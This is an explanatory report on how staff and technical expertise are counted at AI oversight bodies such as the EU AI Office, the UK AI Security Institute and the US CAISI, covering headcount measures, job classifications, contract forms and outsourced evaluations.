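# Counting technical staff at AI oversight bodies and defining technical expertise

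## What a staff count measures and why it is disputed

AI oversight bodies are public bodies that regulate AI, enforce rules on it or test AI models for a government. Politicians, journalists and the bodies themselves publish figures for total and technical staff, and use them to argue that a body is strong or weak. The figures often disagree. In late July 2026, the AI safety unit of the EU AI Office, which supervises the most advanced AI models on the European market, had 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Politico report, relayed on 2 August by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), put the number at 37. In June, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had "over 40", according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s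 AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández).

### Regulators, testing institutes and older agencies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists three powers that the office was to gain on 2 August 2026: to demand documentation from developers, to commission independent evaluations of their models (with access to source code), and to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the developers' obligations had already applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches.

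Powers of this kind also create work for staff who don't work with models. The office sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one batch, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The office has to read the replies, and a lawyer probably handles the copyright questions. The European Commission lists administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the office's staff, alongside technology specialists.

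The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it tests leading AI systems before and after release and informs policymakers about what it finds. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, and Tech Policy Press describes the British approach as wholly dependent on developers' goodwill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, is also a testing body without the power to fine. People in the field still call such bodies AI safety institutes, although both have dropped "safety" from their names.

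Some older agencies have added AI to their existing work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices privacy inside the EU's own institutions, now also oversees the AI systems those institutions use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has begun testing two advanced models, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. The total staff of such an agency is easy to find but nearly useless as a measure, because most of those people may not work on AI. The share of staff time spent on AI is more useful, but an agency may never have had a reason to record it.

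### Heads, hours, posts and movements

Even when it is clear which body is being counted, "how many people work there" has several correct answers. For example, an imaginary unit has a budget for 50 jobs. On 1 January, 40 people work there, 30 full time and 10 half time, each in a separate post. Over the year, 15 people join and 9 leave.

| Measure | What it counts | The imaginary unit |
|---|---|---|
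| Headcount | People, whatever hours they work | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Full-time equivalent (FTE) | Working time in full-time jobs, so that two half-timers make one | 30 + (10 × 0.5) = 35 |
| Authorised posts | Jobs that the budget allows, with or without anyone in them | 50 |
| Filled posts | Authorised posts with somebody in them | 40, which leaves 10 vacant |
| Stock | People in post on a given date | 40 on 1 January, 46 on 31 December |
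| Flow | People who join or leave over a period | 15 in and 9 out, a net gain of 6 |

On the same day, a critic could give this unit's staff count as 35 and a press officer could give it as 50, which is 43 per cent higher, without either of them lying.

Most of these gaps have appeared in counts of the AI Office's staff. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it opened on 16 June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act as a shadow rapporteur (a political group's lead negotiator on a law), counted around 85. He called the office "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). An announced total is an even less firm figure than a count of authorised posts, because it can be announced before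 any budget is approved. Virkkunen's reply of June 2026 puts the office above 140, two years after the opening date.

A single vacancy can matter more than the totals suggest. The post of head of the AI safety unit existed from the AI Office's first day, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it stayed vacant for about eighteen months, until Matthieu Delescluse was appointed in December 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, filled in until then. A count of posts includes the head of unit for that entire period, but a headcount does not, because it counts Sioli only once, in her own job.

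Changes in staff numbers cause the most confusion when they are repeated. On 31 July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with an additional 38 people who would begin to monitor AI companies. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the same 38 as staff the EU "has added". According to the Politico report in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the Commission confirmed the same day that it was looking for contract agents (EU employees on fixed-term or limited contracts) for two of the office's units, and that they would increase its staff during 2027. Neither account links the 38 to those vacancies. If the 38 are these recruits, adding them to the existing 140 to report an office of about 180 is premature by months, perhaps by more than a year.

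### Four choices behind any count

Anyone who counts technical staff decides, knowingly or not, which organisation or unit to cover, who in it is staff, who on the staff is technical, and what date and source to rely on.

The choice of unit can change the result more than any dispute about individual people. Voss wrote that only around 30 of the AI Office's 85 people worked on implementing the AI Act, compared them with a British institute of over 150, and concluded that one country had five times the EU's capacity (150 ÷ 30 = 5). Counting the whole AI Office lowers the ratio to about 1.8 (150 ÷ 85). Voss had a decent reason for the narrow count, because the OECD describes a mandate that goes well beyond enforcement and includes speaking for the Commission in forums such as the G7 and the G20. But he compared that narrow count with the whole British institute, which has its own policy, operations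 and strategy teams. Inferring capacity from headcount is a further leap, since a body that can compel answers needs different people, in different numbers, from one that has to ask for them.

A count for one unit can also be mistaken for a count of the whole body. Stan's figure of 36 covered only the safety unit, but by September the same outlet, The Next Web, was writing that the AI Office had begun enforcement with a team of 36. The office as a whole employs about four times as many. The safety unit also shares enforcement with a separate unit for regulation and compliance, which the plan of May 2024 made responsible for investigations and sanctions. Voss's request for 200 people covered both units together. The figure of 36 is therefore too low for the office as a whole, and probably too low for its enforcement staff.

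A staff count also depends on who counts as staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office's enforcement work, The Brussels Times reports. Nobody seems to include them in the office's total of 140, and doing so would raise it to 200 without any new hires. The same question arises less obviously for contract agents, people on loan from other employers, and consultants.

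"Technical" is even less well defined. When Virkkunen gave the figures of 140 for the office and 40 for the safety unit, she referred to people "the majority of whom have technical backgrounds", particularly in cybersecurity. If she meant the safety unit, which is the more natural reading, that is at least 21 people; if she meant the whole office, it is at least 71. It is also unclear what counts as a technical background. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades in digital policy but, according to Politico, no specific experience in AI safety. He would count as technical if the criterion were a scientific degree, but not if it were work on AI models. The British institute claims "100+ technical staff" and lists its policy, operations and strategy people separately, so it evidently uses some criterion, but it doesn't state one with the number.

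A staff count also depends on its date and source, which readers tend to overlook. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, gives about 145 employees for the AI Office, citing a Commission official, and about 35 for the supervision of the strongest models, citing an outside researcher's estimate. The official can presumably look the number up, while the researcher has to work it out from public information. Both figures may be right, but the ratio between them (35 ÷ 145 ≈ 24 per cent) combines two different kinds of evidence. Open-ended figures can also stay on a website long after they are out of date, because they remain technically true. The Commission's description of an office with "more than 125" staff, for example, was still true once the office had passed 140.

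### Who uses the figures

Legislators use staff counts to press the executive. After revelations about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen had an incentive to show that the office was ready, and she cited ENISA's help to the Commission as well as the figures of 140 and 40. Voss wanted to show that the office was not ready. In 2024 he asked for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025, a figure he took from the Commission's promise for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Since then, he has said that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

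Budget authorities, meaning the parliaments and finance ministries that vote the money, have a narrower interest in whether the posts they paid for are filled. Voss also complained that the 80 additional staff the Commission had promised for the AI Act in December 2023 seemed to him, a year later, to be spread across the office's other tasks. An empty post may mean that a body asked for more posts than it needed, or that it cannot hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames low pay, slow procedures and the pressure to recruit from across the member states, none of which more authorised posts would fix.

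Campaigners and outside researchers mostly want to show a shortfall, so they also need an estimate of how many staff the job requires. Dagens PS compares its figure of 35 supervisors with a probable need for more than 150. The first number is an estimate of current staff, but the second depends on what good supervision is thought to involve, and someone who thinks the office should rely on outside evaluators will arrive at a smaller figure from the same facts. Not every advocate focuses on numbers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that resources "aren't everything" (in retranslation from the Greek) and asked for competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials inside the office also consider it understaffed. They know the workload better than anyone outside,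 but they would also benefit from having more colleagues.

Staff counts appeal to journalists because they offer a contrast. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian version of the Politico story, opens by contrasting the world's most powerful AI companies with a team of "only 37" European officials. The word "only" implies that 37 is too few, but the article gives no argument for this.

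Finally, oversight bodies can use staff counts to attract recruits. The British institute advertises its 100-plus technical staff, with their experience in "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", alongside £66 million a year in funding and leaders who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers deciding whether to leave a company want to know who their new colleagues would be, and a large technical team appeals to them, so the institute has a reason to count generously. The AI Office is less able to compete this way because the Commission does not usually disclose the names of junior officials. Outsiders know about the safety unit's members from the few who have appeared in public, including a former Google employee from Zurich who was on stage with Delescluse at an event in London.

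## Who counts as technical: job titles, qualifications, skills and tasks

An employer can decide whether somebody is technical by their job title or the occupational code behind it, their degree or professional background, their tested abilities, or the tasks they do at work. Title-based definitions rely on the title, the code or the recruitment profile, while skill-based definitions rely on abilities or tasks. Degrees fall between the two because an employer can find them in a file, like a title, but treats them as evidence of skill.

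A machine-learning engineer who trains models all day counts as technical whether the criterion is job title, qualifications, skills or tasks, and a receptionist does not count under any of them. For auditors, security experts, social scientists who study AI, and engineers who now manage other engineers, the result depends on the criterion. AI oversight bodies recruit all of these people, so their totals for technical staff depend heavily on which criterion is used.

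### Job titles and occupational codes

Job titles are the easiest thing to count. The US federal government groups most of its jobs into "series" by type of work, each with a four-digit code. Data Science, for example, is 1560, according to *Artificial Intelligence* from the careers guide Go Government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, collects a snapshot of every agency's workforce each month. According to OPM's *Data sources*, analysts commonly use the snapshot to find out how many IT specialists work in the federal government. They can do this without interviews, and anyone using the same file will get the same number.

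That number may not be much use, though, because one IT specialist may secure the servers on which colleagues test AI models while another resets passwords. The Data Science code (1560) looks more promising, but it also leaves people out. OPM created it in December 2021 after running focus groups on what data scientists do. In the accompanying memo, quoted in ExecutiveGov (2021), OPM's Kimberly Holden explained that the right series for a data scientist's job depends on the domain expertise involved. A biologist who spends her days building statistical models can presumably stay in a biology series, and would then be missing from a count of staff in the 1560 series.

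Titles are also easy to change. If a body renames its policy analysts "AI specialists", a title-based count of its technical staff will rise even though the analysts have no new skills.

### Degrees and backgrounds

A degree is harder to rename than a job title. A vacancy notice for a Data Science post, copied on the job board usa.jobs, lists degrees in mathematics, statistics, computer science, data science or a directly related field. A count of people with those degrees would include someone who graduated in mathematics in 1995 and has managed budgets ever since, but exclude someone who left university early and has trained language models for six years. Delescluse's doctorate in neuroscience might or might not count as "directly related", because some neuroscience consists mostly of statistics and programming, and some involves very little of either.

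"Technical background", Virkkunen's phrase, is looser still, since it could also mean a previous employer or a decade in telecoms regulation.

Degrees also matter less in US government hiring than they used to. OPM's 2026 standards for technology staff have no degree requirement, according to a Nextgov/FCW article excerpted by beSpacific, and OPM is now rewriting the standards for all 604 occupational series. If agencies hire the way OPM wants, a count of relevant degrees will probably miss more competent technical staff every year.

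### Tested skills

One possible remedy is to test people, which is roughly what OPM now wants. In *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative* (2026), OPM director Scott Kupor told agencies to rely less on educational credentials and self-reported experience. The memo introduced a skills framework for the IT Management series, 2210. More than 24,000 federal employees and supervisors took part in the survey behind the framework, which asked how important each of 84 competencies was in IT work. The survey measures which skills people think the work requires, not how many people have them.

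The qualification standard that followed makes comparison harder still. OPM sets the proficiency each grade needs in *general* competencies only. Agencies choose the technical competencies themselves after analysing the job (Kupor, 2026, *Competency-Based Qualification Standards for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210*). This is sensible for hiring, since a tax agency and a weather service need different engineers. But if each reports 20 people who passed a technical assessment, the two groups may have passed quite different assessments. Staff who joined before the change may never have taken one.

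Even if every agency used the same skills test, it would also count people whose employer doesn't use their skills. For example, the director of a testing body might be able to train a model from scratch but spend her week in meetings with ministers. She would pass, but she wouldn't increase the number of models the body could test that month.

### Tasks performed

A task-based count leaves the director out, because it goes by what people spend their time on. OPM has written down a version of this criterion. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, gives agencies four conditions for treating a job as an AI position:

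- The work fits OPM's definition of AI work.
- The employee does it on a regular and continuous basis.
- It takes up at least 25 per cent of the employee's time.
- The agency would require higher-level AI knowledge and skills when hiring for the job.

The agency may also add "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in brackets to the official job title if AI work takes up most of the employee's time. An employee who spends 30 per cent of the week on AI can therefore hold an AI position without "AI" in the title, so a count of titles will be lower than a count of positions even under the same rules.

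OPM's definition is especially awkward for oversight bodies. Hinton describes AI work as designing and developing systems that use techniques such as machine learning, to create, deliver and maintain algorithms and language models. Taken literally, that covers people who build AI, whereas evaluators in a testing body mostly study how other people's systems behave. A reasonable personnel officer would probably still count them because they write a lot of software around the models, but a stricter one could exclude them based on the wording.

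A count based on tasks can include people whom a count based on job codes would miss. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that the Internal Revenue Service had lost 63 employees who had been working on AI to staff reductions, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Counting only employees under the Data Science code could not have produced that number, because the people who use AI tools to rewrite sixty-year-old tax software may well have an IT title.

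The drawback is that someone has to know what each employee does and decide which of that work is AI. Agencies have trouble deciding what counts as AI even when they are counting software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the civilian agencies, found that the State Department had removed 15 entries from its official inventory of AI uses because they were not AI. People are harder to classify than software because their tasks change from month to month and they may disagree with the label.

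### The AI Office's "Technology Specialists"

In July 2026 the AI Office began looking for new enforcement staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 contract posts for 2027, subject to the budget, under four profiles: Technology Specialist, Legal Officer, Operations Specialist and Paralegal. The Commission does not say how many posts will go to each profile, so the number of technical staff the office expects to gain cannot yet be calculated, even if every Technology Specialist counts as technical.

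There are good reasons not to be happy with that. The Commission divides the Technology Specialist profile into ten sub-profiles and also welcomes candidates with a mix of skills. It does not rank the sub-profiles by how technical they are. Going by its descriptions, they sort roughly like this:

| Sub-profile | Experience that the Commission lists | Does the job require building or testing models? |
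|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Language models, AI agents, large-scale training, computer vision | Yes |
| AI safety | Model evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment, risk assessment | Mostly |
| AI software engineering | Complex AI systems, or strong general software engineering with an interest in AI | Mostly |
| AI security | Protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), security audits, AI-enabled cyber threats | Partly |
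| AI infrastructure | Chips, computing for training and running models, hardware supply chains | Partly |
| AI risk areas | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber, harmful manipulation, other public risks | Not necessarily |
| Sociotechnical | Experiments, surveys and analyses of AI's effects on society | Not necessarily |
| Audit and compliance | Checking AI systems against legal requirements, planning how to fix gaps | Not necessarily |
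| Technical project management | Running complex AI projects, coordinating teams | No |
| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, economics of AI, game theory | No |

Half of the sub-profiles, from risk areas down to foresight, could go to people who have never trained or evaluated a model, though they may be excellent hires. If the office announces in 2027 that it has recruited 25 Technology Specialists, the announcement would be accurate whether all of them or none were machine-learning engineers.

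The Technology Specialist profile also overlaps with the others. "Technical Project Managers" are classed as Technology Specialists, while "Project Managers" are classed as Operations Specialists. The Commission wants technical project managers to drive complex AI projects to completion and coordinate multidisciplinary teams, and project managers to lead operational processes in complex environments with many stakeholders. Many experienced project managers could apply as either. The Commission tells candidates who fit more than one profile to pick the one that interests them most, so whether such a person is later counted as technical may depend on which profile they preferred.

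A degree-based criterion would not give a clearer answer, at least from what the Commission has published. The Commission requires a law degree from Legal Officers but names no degree subject for Technology Specialists, so the post could go to a self-taught engineer or a sociologist. It does not announce a technical exam either. Candidates may have to sit multiple-choice tests run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and the Commission may interview them about the competences that a particular post needs. A good interviewer can learn a lot about someone's technical ability, but an interview does not produce a score that outsiders can compare.

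The task criterion would work better, because the Commission describes the tasks in some detail. Technology Specialists may build benchmarks and run model evaluations. They may also investigate suspected breaches of the AI Act, monitor the market, deal with companies and contribute to enforcement procedures. Only the benchmark and evaluation work clearly needs an engineer. Mixed teams carry out the investigations, and the Legal Officers on them do much the same investigative work, so a count of everyone who investigates AI models would include lawyers.

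The Commission wrote the call to find useful people, and a wide profile with a vague title is a reasonable way to do that. The Commission also reserves the right to give successful candidates a different job title and description later. But using "Technology Specialist" as a statistical category would cause problems.

### American attempts to count AI staff

The US government has been trying to count its AI staff for nearly six years, and its experience suggests that a law and a large personnel agency are not enough to produce a count. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told the Office of Personnel Management to identify the skills that AI jobs need, create or update an occupational series for those jobs, estimate how many employees hold them in each agency, and forecast how many each agency would need in two and five years. Congress gave it 18 months, until June 2022.

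GAO found that by September 2023 OPM had identified the skills needed for AI work, but had not established an occupational series, estimated the number of AI staff or forecast how many would be needed. OPM's list of skills, published in July 2023, classes 43 competencies as general and 14 as technical. Anyone using the list to identify technical staff would have to rely on those 14.

OPM told GAO that competing legislative priorities had delayed it, but it also objected to a single AI series. *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) quotes OPM's response that such a series would be "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions". The objection is reasonable. Mathematicians, IT staff, data scientists and many others do AI work, and moving an epidemiologist into an AI series because she builds models might cut her off from the career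 that made her useful. But without a single series, there is no code to look up. Each agency has to check its own positions against the four conditions in Hinton's guidance, and 23 large civilian agencies are unlikely to apply them in the same way.

It is also unclear whether OPM used the 25 per cent rule to estimate the number of AI positions, because it finished the estimate before agencies received the rule. In 2023 OPM told GAO that it would start the estimate once it had finished studying the occupation. When Hinton's guidance came out on 29 April 2024, OPM was still conducting that study, but it reported that it had already completed the estimate and the forecasts separately. The memo gives none of the numbers. OPM may have used a draft of the rule. If it did not, the estimate rests on some other definition and should not be compared with a later count that uses the rule.

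OPM and GAO seem to disagree on whether OPM has carried out the recommendation. In May 2024 GAO accepted that OPM had made the estimate and the forecast but kept the recommendation open, because OPM had neither created an AI series nor updated an existing one. In an appendix to its budget documents for fiscal year 2026, OPM replied that it had completed its corrective actions on the whole recommendation and was reporting them to GAO. OPM may think that the guidance letting agencies put "AI" in brackets after a title counts as updating the existing series. GAO's note on the open recommendation does not mention that guidance, so it is unclear whether its auditors have considered this reading.

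Two days after its audit of the civilian agencies, GAO published one of the Defense Department under the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It found a different problem: the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills, although it had invested billions of dollars in AI. The department usually defines a workforce and then marks the relevant people with a code in its data systems. For AI, it was about halfway through this process. It had written "work roles", which are sets of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require, and had named some occupations whose members do AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for entering the roles in the data systems or set a timetable for doing so.

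The department only partly accepted this, complaining that work roles were being conflated with occupational series, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. The distinction is real, because work roles describe tasks and occupational series describe titles. A computer scientist belongs to her occupation whether or not she works on AI, while a logistics officer who looks after a forecasting model could have an AI work role without being in a computing occupation. Still, the department could not count its people by work role until it had entered the codes. In August 2024 it promised to do that by September 2026 and to finish the remaining steps by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further information. Its plans also continued to use the labels "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", which both include AI staff, so anyone adding up figures from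 different plans could easily count some people twice.

In 2026 the emphasis has moved from counting technical staff to hiring them. Bordoloi (2026) reports that in August OPM told agencies to include strategies for recruiting AI, cybersecurity, software engineering and data science staff in workforce plans due by 30 September. One recommended source is Tech Force, a programme that brings in early-career software and data engineers for two years. It had hired about 300 people against a target of 1,000, which officials had hoped to reach as early as the end of March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans* (2026). The figure of 300 is easy to interpret because it covers only people hired through one programme, but that also makes it a poor guide to how many AI staff the government has.

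OPM has also shrunk while taking on this work. GAO found that it eliminated ten of its own offices and that its number of employees aged 60 or over fell by 49 per cent between December 2024 and March 2026. Some of those who left presumably knew the classification system well. An official count of technical staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to start from the same federal codes and guidance, so it would have the same gaps.

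### One unit, three totals

A hypothetical unit of 40 people, similar to a team that a body might build from the AI Office's profiles, shows how much the count of technical staff depends on the criterion. In this example, the machine-learning staff can design and run a model evaluation and defend the result, and the software engineers and security specialists can build and protect the systems around it. Nobody else in the unit can do either.

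| Group | People | Recruited as Technology Specialists | Have engineering skills | Can run a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers and engineers | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Software engineers | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Security specialists | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Social scientists of AI | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Technical project managers | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Auditors | 3 | 3 | – | – |
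| Lawyers and administrators | 8 | – | – | – |
| **Technical staff** | **40 in all** | **32** | **21** | **12** |

The unit is 80 per cent technical (32 people) by recruitment profile, 52.5 per cent (21) by engineering skill and 30 per cent (12) by ability to run an evaluation. The largest total is 2.7 times the smallest. If an official told a parliament that "the majority" of the unit was technical, the statement would be true under the first definition, true under the second, though only by one person, and false under the third. Virkkunen made the same kind of claim about the AI Office.

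A total based on degrees could vary widely. If two of the machine-learning engineers never finished university, it would leave them out. If three of the social scientists studied statistics, it would probably include them, and a lawyer with a first degree in physics would count only if physics were on the list of technical subjects.

The task criterion produces several totals of its own, because it needs a threshold. Suppose that everyone in the unit works full time and that they divide their weeks like this:

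| Share of time spent on model evaluations | Who | People | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 machine-learning staff, 2 software engineers, 1 security specialist | 12 | 9.6 |
| 40% | 2 social scientists | 2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 3 machine-learning staff, 3 software engineers | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3 security specialists | 3 | 0.3 |
| None | Everyone else | 17 | 0 |

With a threshold of 25 per cent of a person's time, as in OPM's guidance, 20 people do evaluation work (12 + 2 + 6). If the threshold is most of a person's time, the figure falls to 12. The unit's evaluation work amounts to 12.5 full-time equivalents. Twelve people can run an evaluation, but they are not the same 12 who spend most of their time on evaluation work. Three of the machine-learning staff can run one but spend most of their time on other things, while three of their colleagues spend most of their time on evaluation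 work but cannot run one. Two accurate reports could therefore both give a figure of 12 but differ on three of the people counted.

### The case for a broad definition and the case for a narrow one

Supporters of a broad definition can point to the work itself. Testing whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon requires a person who can tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds dangerous, and that person is more likely to be a biologist than a programmer. Finding out whether a model manipulates people requires experiments with human subjects, which social scientists regularly design. A case under the AI Act may depend on whether a company assessed its risks properly and kept adequate records, which auditors commonly assess. Hinton's guidance also describes AI work as multidisciplinary, with domain knowledge alongside mathematics and computer science.

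If parliaments and journalists judged an oversight body only by how many machine-learning engineers it employed, its managers would have a reason to hire one more engineer when they needed a second auditor. A broad definition of technical staff removes that incentive, but it also gives managers a reason to put "technical" in as many job titles as possible.

The argument for a narrow definition is that only some staff can run or check an evaluation. The AI Office can commission evaluations from outside experts, but someone in the office still has to judge whether they were done well. If a developer disputes a result, someone has to rerun the test, look for the error and explain it to the people who built the model. An auditor or a forecaster can't fill in for that person. A broad total also hides losses in the group that is probably hardest to replace. If six of the unit's 12 machine-learning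 staff leave for industry, its narrow total falls by half, but its broad total falls by only 19 per cent, from 32 to 26.

Much of the disagreement is about whether these groups can replace one another, and mostly they can't. Suppose each evaluation needs three machine-learning staff and one social scientist. The unit has enough machine-learning staff for four evaluations at a time (12 ÷ 3) and enough social scientists for five, so it can run four. If it hires ten more auditors, its broad total rises from 32 to 42, but it can still run only four evaluations. If it doubles its machine-learning staff instead, its narrow total rises from 12 to 24, but it can run only five evaluations because it has only five social scientists.

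So either total can grow a lot while the unit's capacity to test models barely increases. For an AI safety institute, whose main job is testing, the narrow figure is probably the better single guide, because engineers who can run evaluations are the staff it is most likely to lack. A broad figure is more defensible for a regulator such as the AI Office, which has to investigate companies as well as models. But a broad figure of 32 is much more useful if readers can also see that it includes 12 machine-learning staff and three auditors.

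## Who counts as staff: contractors, secondees, fellows and outside experts

Governments mostly count staff by payroll or type of contract. An engineer who tests AI models full-time in a government office can therefore meet every criterion for technical staff and still be missing from the office's count, because a university or consultancy employs her. This makes staff counts a potentially poor guide to who does the work, especially in AI testing, where oversight bodies get some of their expertise through secondments and contracts.

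A count can also be too high. When a body lends an employee (a secondee) to a ministry for a year, it often keeps paying him, so he stays in its count while he works on something else. If the ministry counts everyone working there, he appears twice in the national total.

### Contract forms at the European Commission

The European Commission's staff categories apply to the people who work at the AI Office. These categories mainly separate people in establishment plan posts (the posts that the budget authorities allow) from "external personnel". The Commission's *Working documents 2027* (2026), which accompany the draft EU budget, cover the two groups separately.

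| Form of engagement | Who employs the person | Where the Commission's budget documents usually put them |
|---|---|---|
| Official | The Commission, permanently | Establishment plan |
| Temporary agent | The Commission, often for a fixed term | Establishment plan |
| Contract agent | The Commission, for a limited term | External personnel |
| Seconded national expert | Usually a national administration | External personnel |
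| Agency worker | A temporary employment agency | External personnel |
| Consultant on site | A company with a service contract | Neither |

Contract agents are employed by the European Commission and may run model evaluations full time, but the budget classes them as external staff. A count of the AI Office's authorised posts would therefore leave out all of the roughly 40 contract agents it hopes to recruit in 2027. Their legal category is "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although the work includes investigating AI companies. The Commission offers them one-year contracts, which can be extended to a total of six years. It also reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

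The two groups also can't be added directly, because an establishment plan lists posts, while the Commission measures external personnel in full-time equivalents. The Commission publishes a summary table that gives full-time equivalents for every category of staff, but it covers only whole institutions and bodies, so it has no separate figure for the AI Office, which is one directorate in one department.

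In 2025, when the Commission proposed that the AI Office should supervise more AI systems, it estimated the extra work at 53 full-time equivalents: 5 in establishment-plan posts, 43 contract agents and 5 seconded national experts. The office was to find 15 of these by moving people from other tasks and recruit the other 38, all as external staff, whom the Commission does not count as holding posts. This is probably where Fortune's 38 "additional" people came from. If so, Fortune reported an estimate of working time as a number of people.

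It is less clear which categories the AI Office includes in its own total. In the reply that Pisonero Hernández quotes, Virkkunen wrote that the office "employs" more than 140 staff members. Strictly, that covers contract agents but not agency workers or seconded national experts, whose home administrations normally continue to employ and pay them. But officials rarely use the word so strictly, and an internal staff list may well include everyone who works at the office.

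### Federal employees and associates in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that has long relied on people it does not employ, whom it calls associates. NIST has thousands of associates, including guest researchers, contractors and students, so a count of everyone who works there is much larger than a count of its employees.

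NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists several ways to join the centre's work, including federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations. Only federal hires would reliably appear in the Office of Personnel Management's workforce data. A guest researcher may spend the same hours on the same evaluations, but usually has another employer. NIST does not say how many people have joined by each route.

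Agencies can also borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, but not ordinary companies. A loan normally lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. It can be either a detail or an appointment. A professor on detail remains her university's employee, and the agency may reimburse the university for her salary. A professor on appointment becomes a temporary federal employee. A count of federal employees at CAISI would therefore include a professor on appointment but not one on detail, even if they did identical work.

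The title "fellow" is even less informative. Some fellows in US agencies hold fixed-term federal appointments, while others receive a stipend from a foundation or a scientific society. Anyone counting staff has to check who pays the fellows, and for how long, before including them.

### Civil servants, contractors and secondees in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute's direct employees are civil servants, many of them on fixed terms. British departments publish workforce figures that separate payroll staff from non-payroll staff. The non-payroll group includes agency workers, interim managers and specialist contractors, known together as contingent labour. These figures cover whole departments, so they don't show how many contractors work at the institute.

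Secondees are harder to count. If a university lends the institute a researcher and keeps paying her, she probably won't appear in the department's payroll figures, but the institute could reasonably include her in its "100+ technical staff". People on loan from the intelligence services are harder still to count, because those services don't normally disclose whom they lend or how many. An institute that studies cyberattacks and weapons risks has an obvious use for such people, but outsiders can't tell how much they add to its capacity.

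The institute also pays for work by people who never join it. It hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risk that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired. In *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology sought an outside organisation to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people who would deliver the 2025/2026 edition, including technical specialists. It awarded the contract for £720,000 before VAT. A payroll count would include the institute's own people in the secretariat but none of those specialists.

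Even reviewing how the institute assesses risk can be outside work. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records offers of about £64,000 for such a review, which would pay for a specialist for some months at most. If the institute listed the reviewers among its experts, their names would stay on the list long after their work had ended.

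### The evaluations that the AI Office buys

The AI Office buys technical work on a larger scale. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice that shares its main title with the law, seeks outside contractors to help the office monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose AI models. The tender is worth €9.08 million and has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of them concern particular risks:

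- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way AI and society interact

The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

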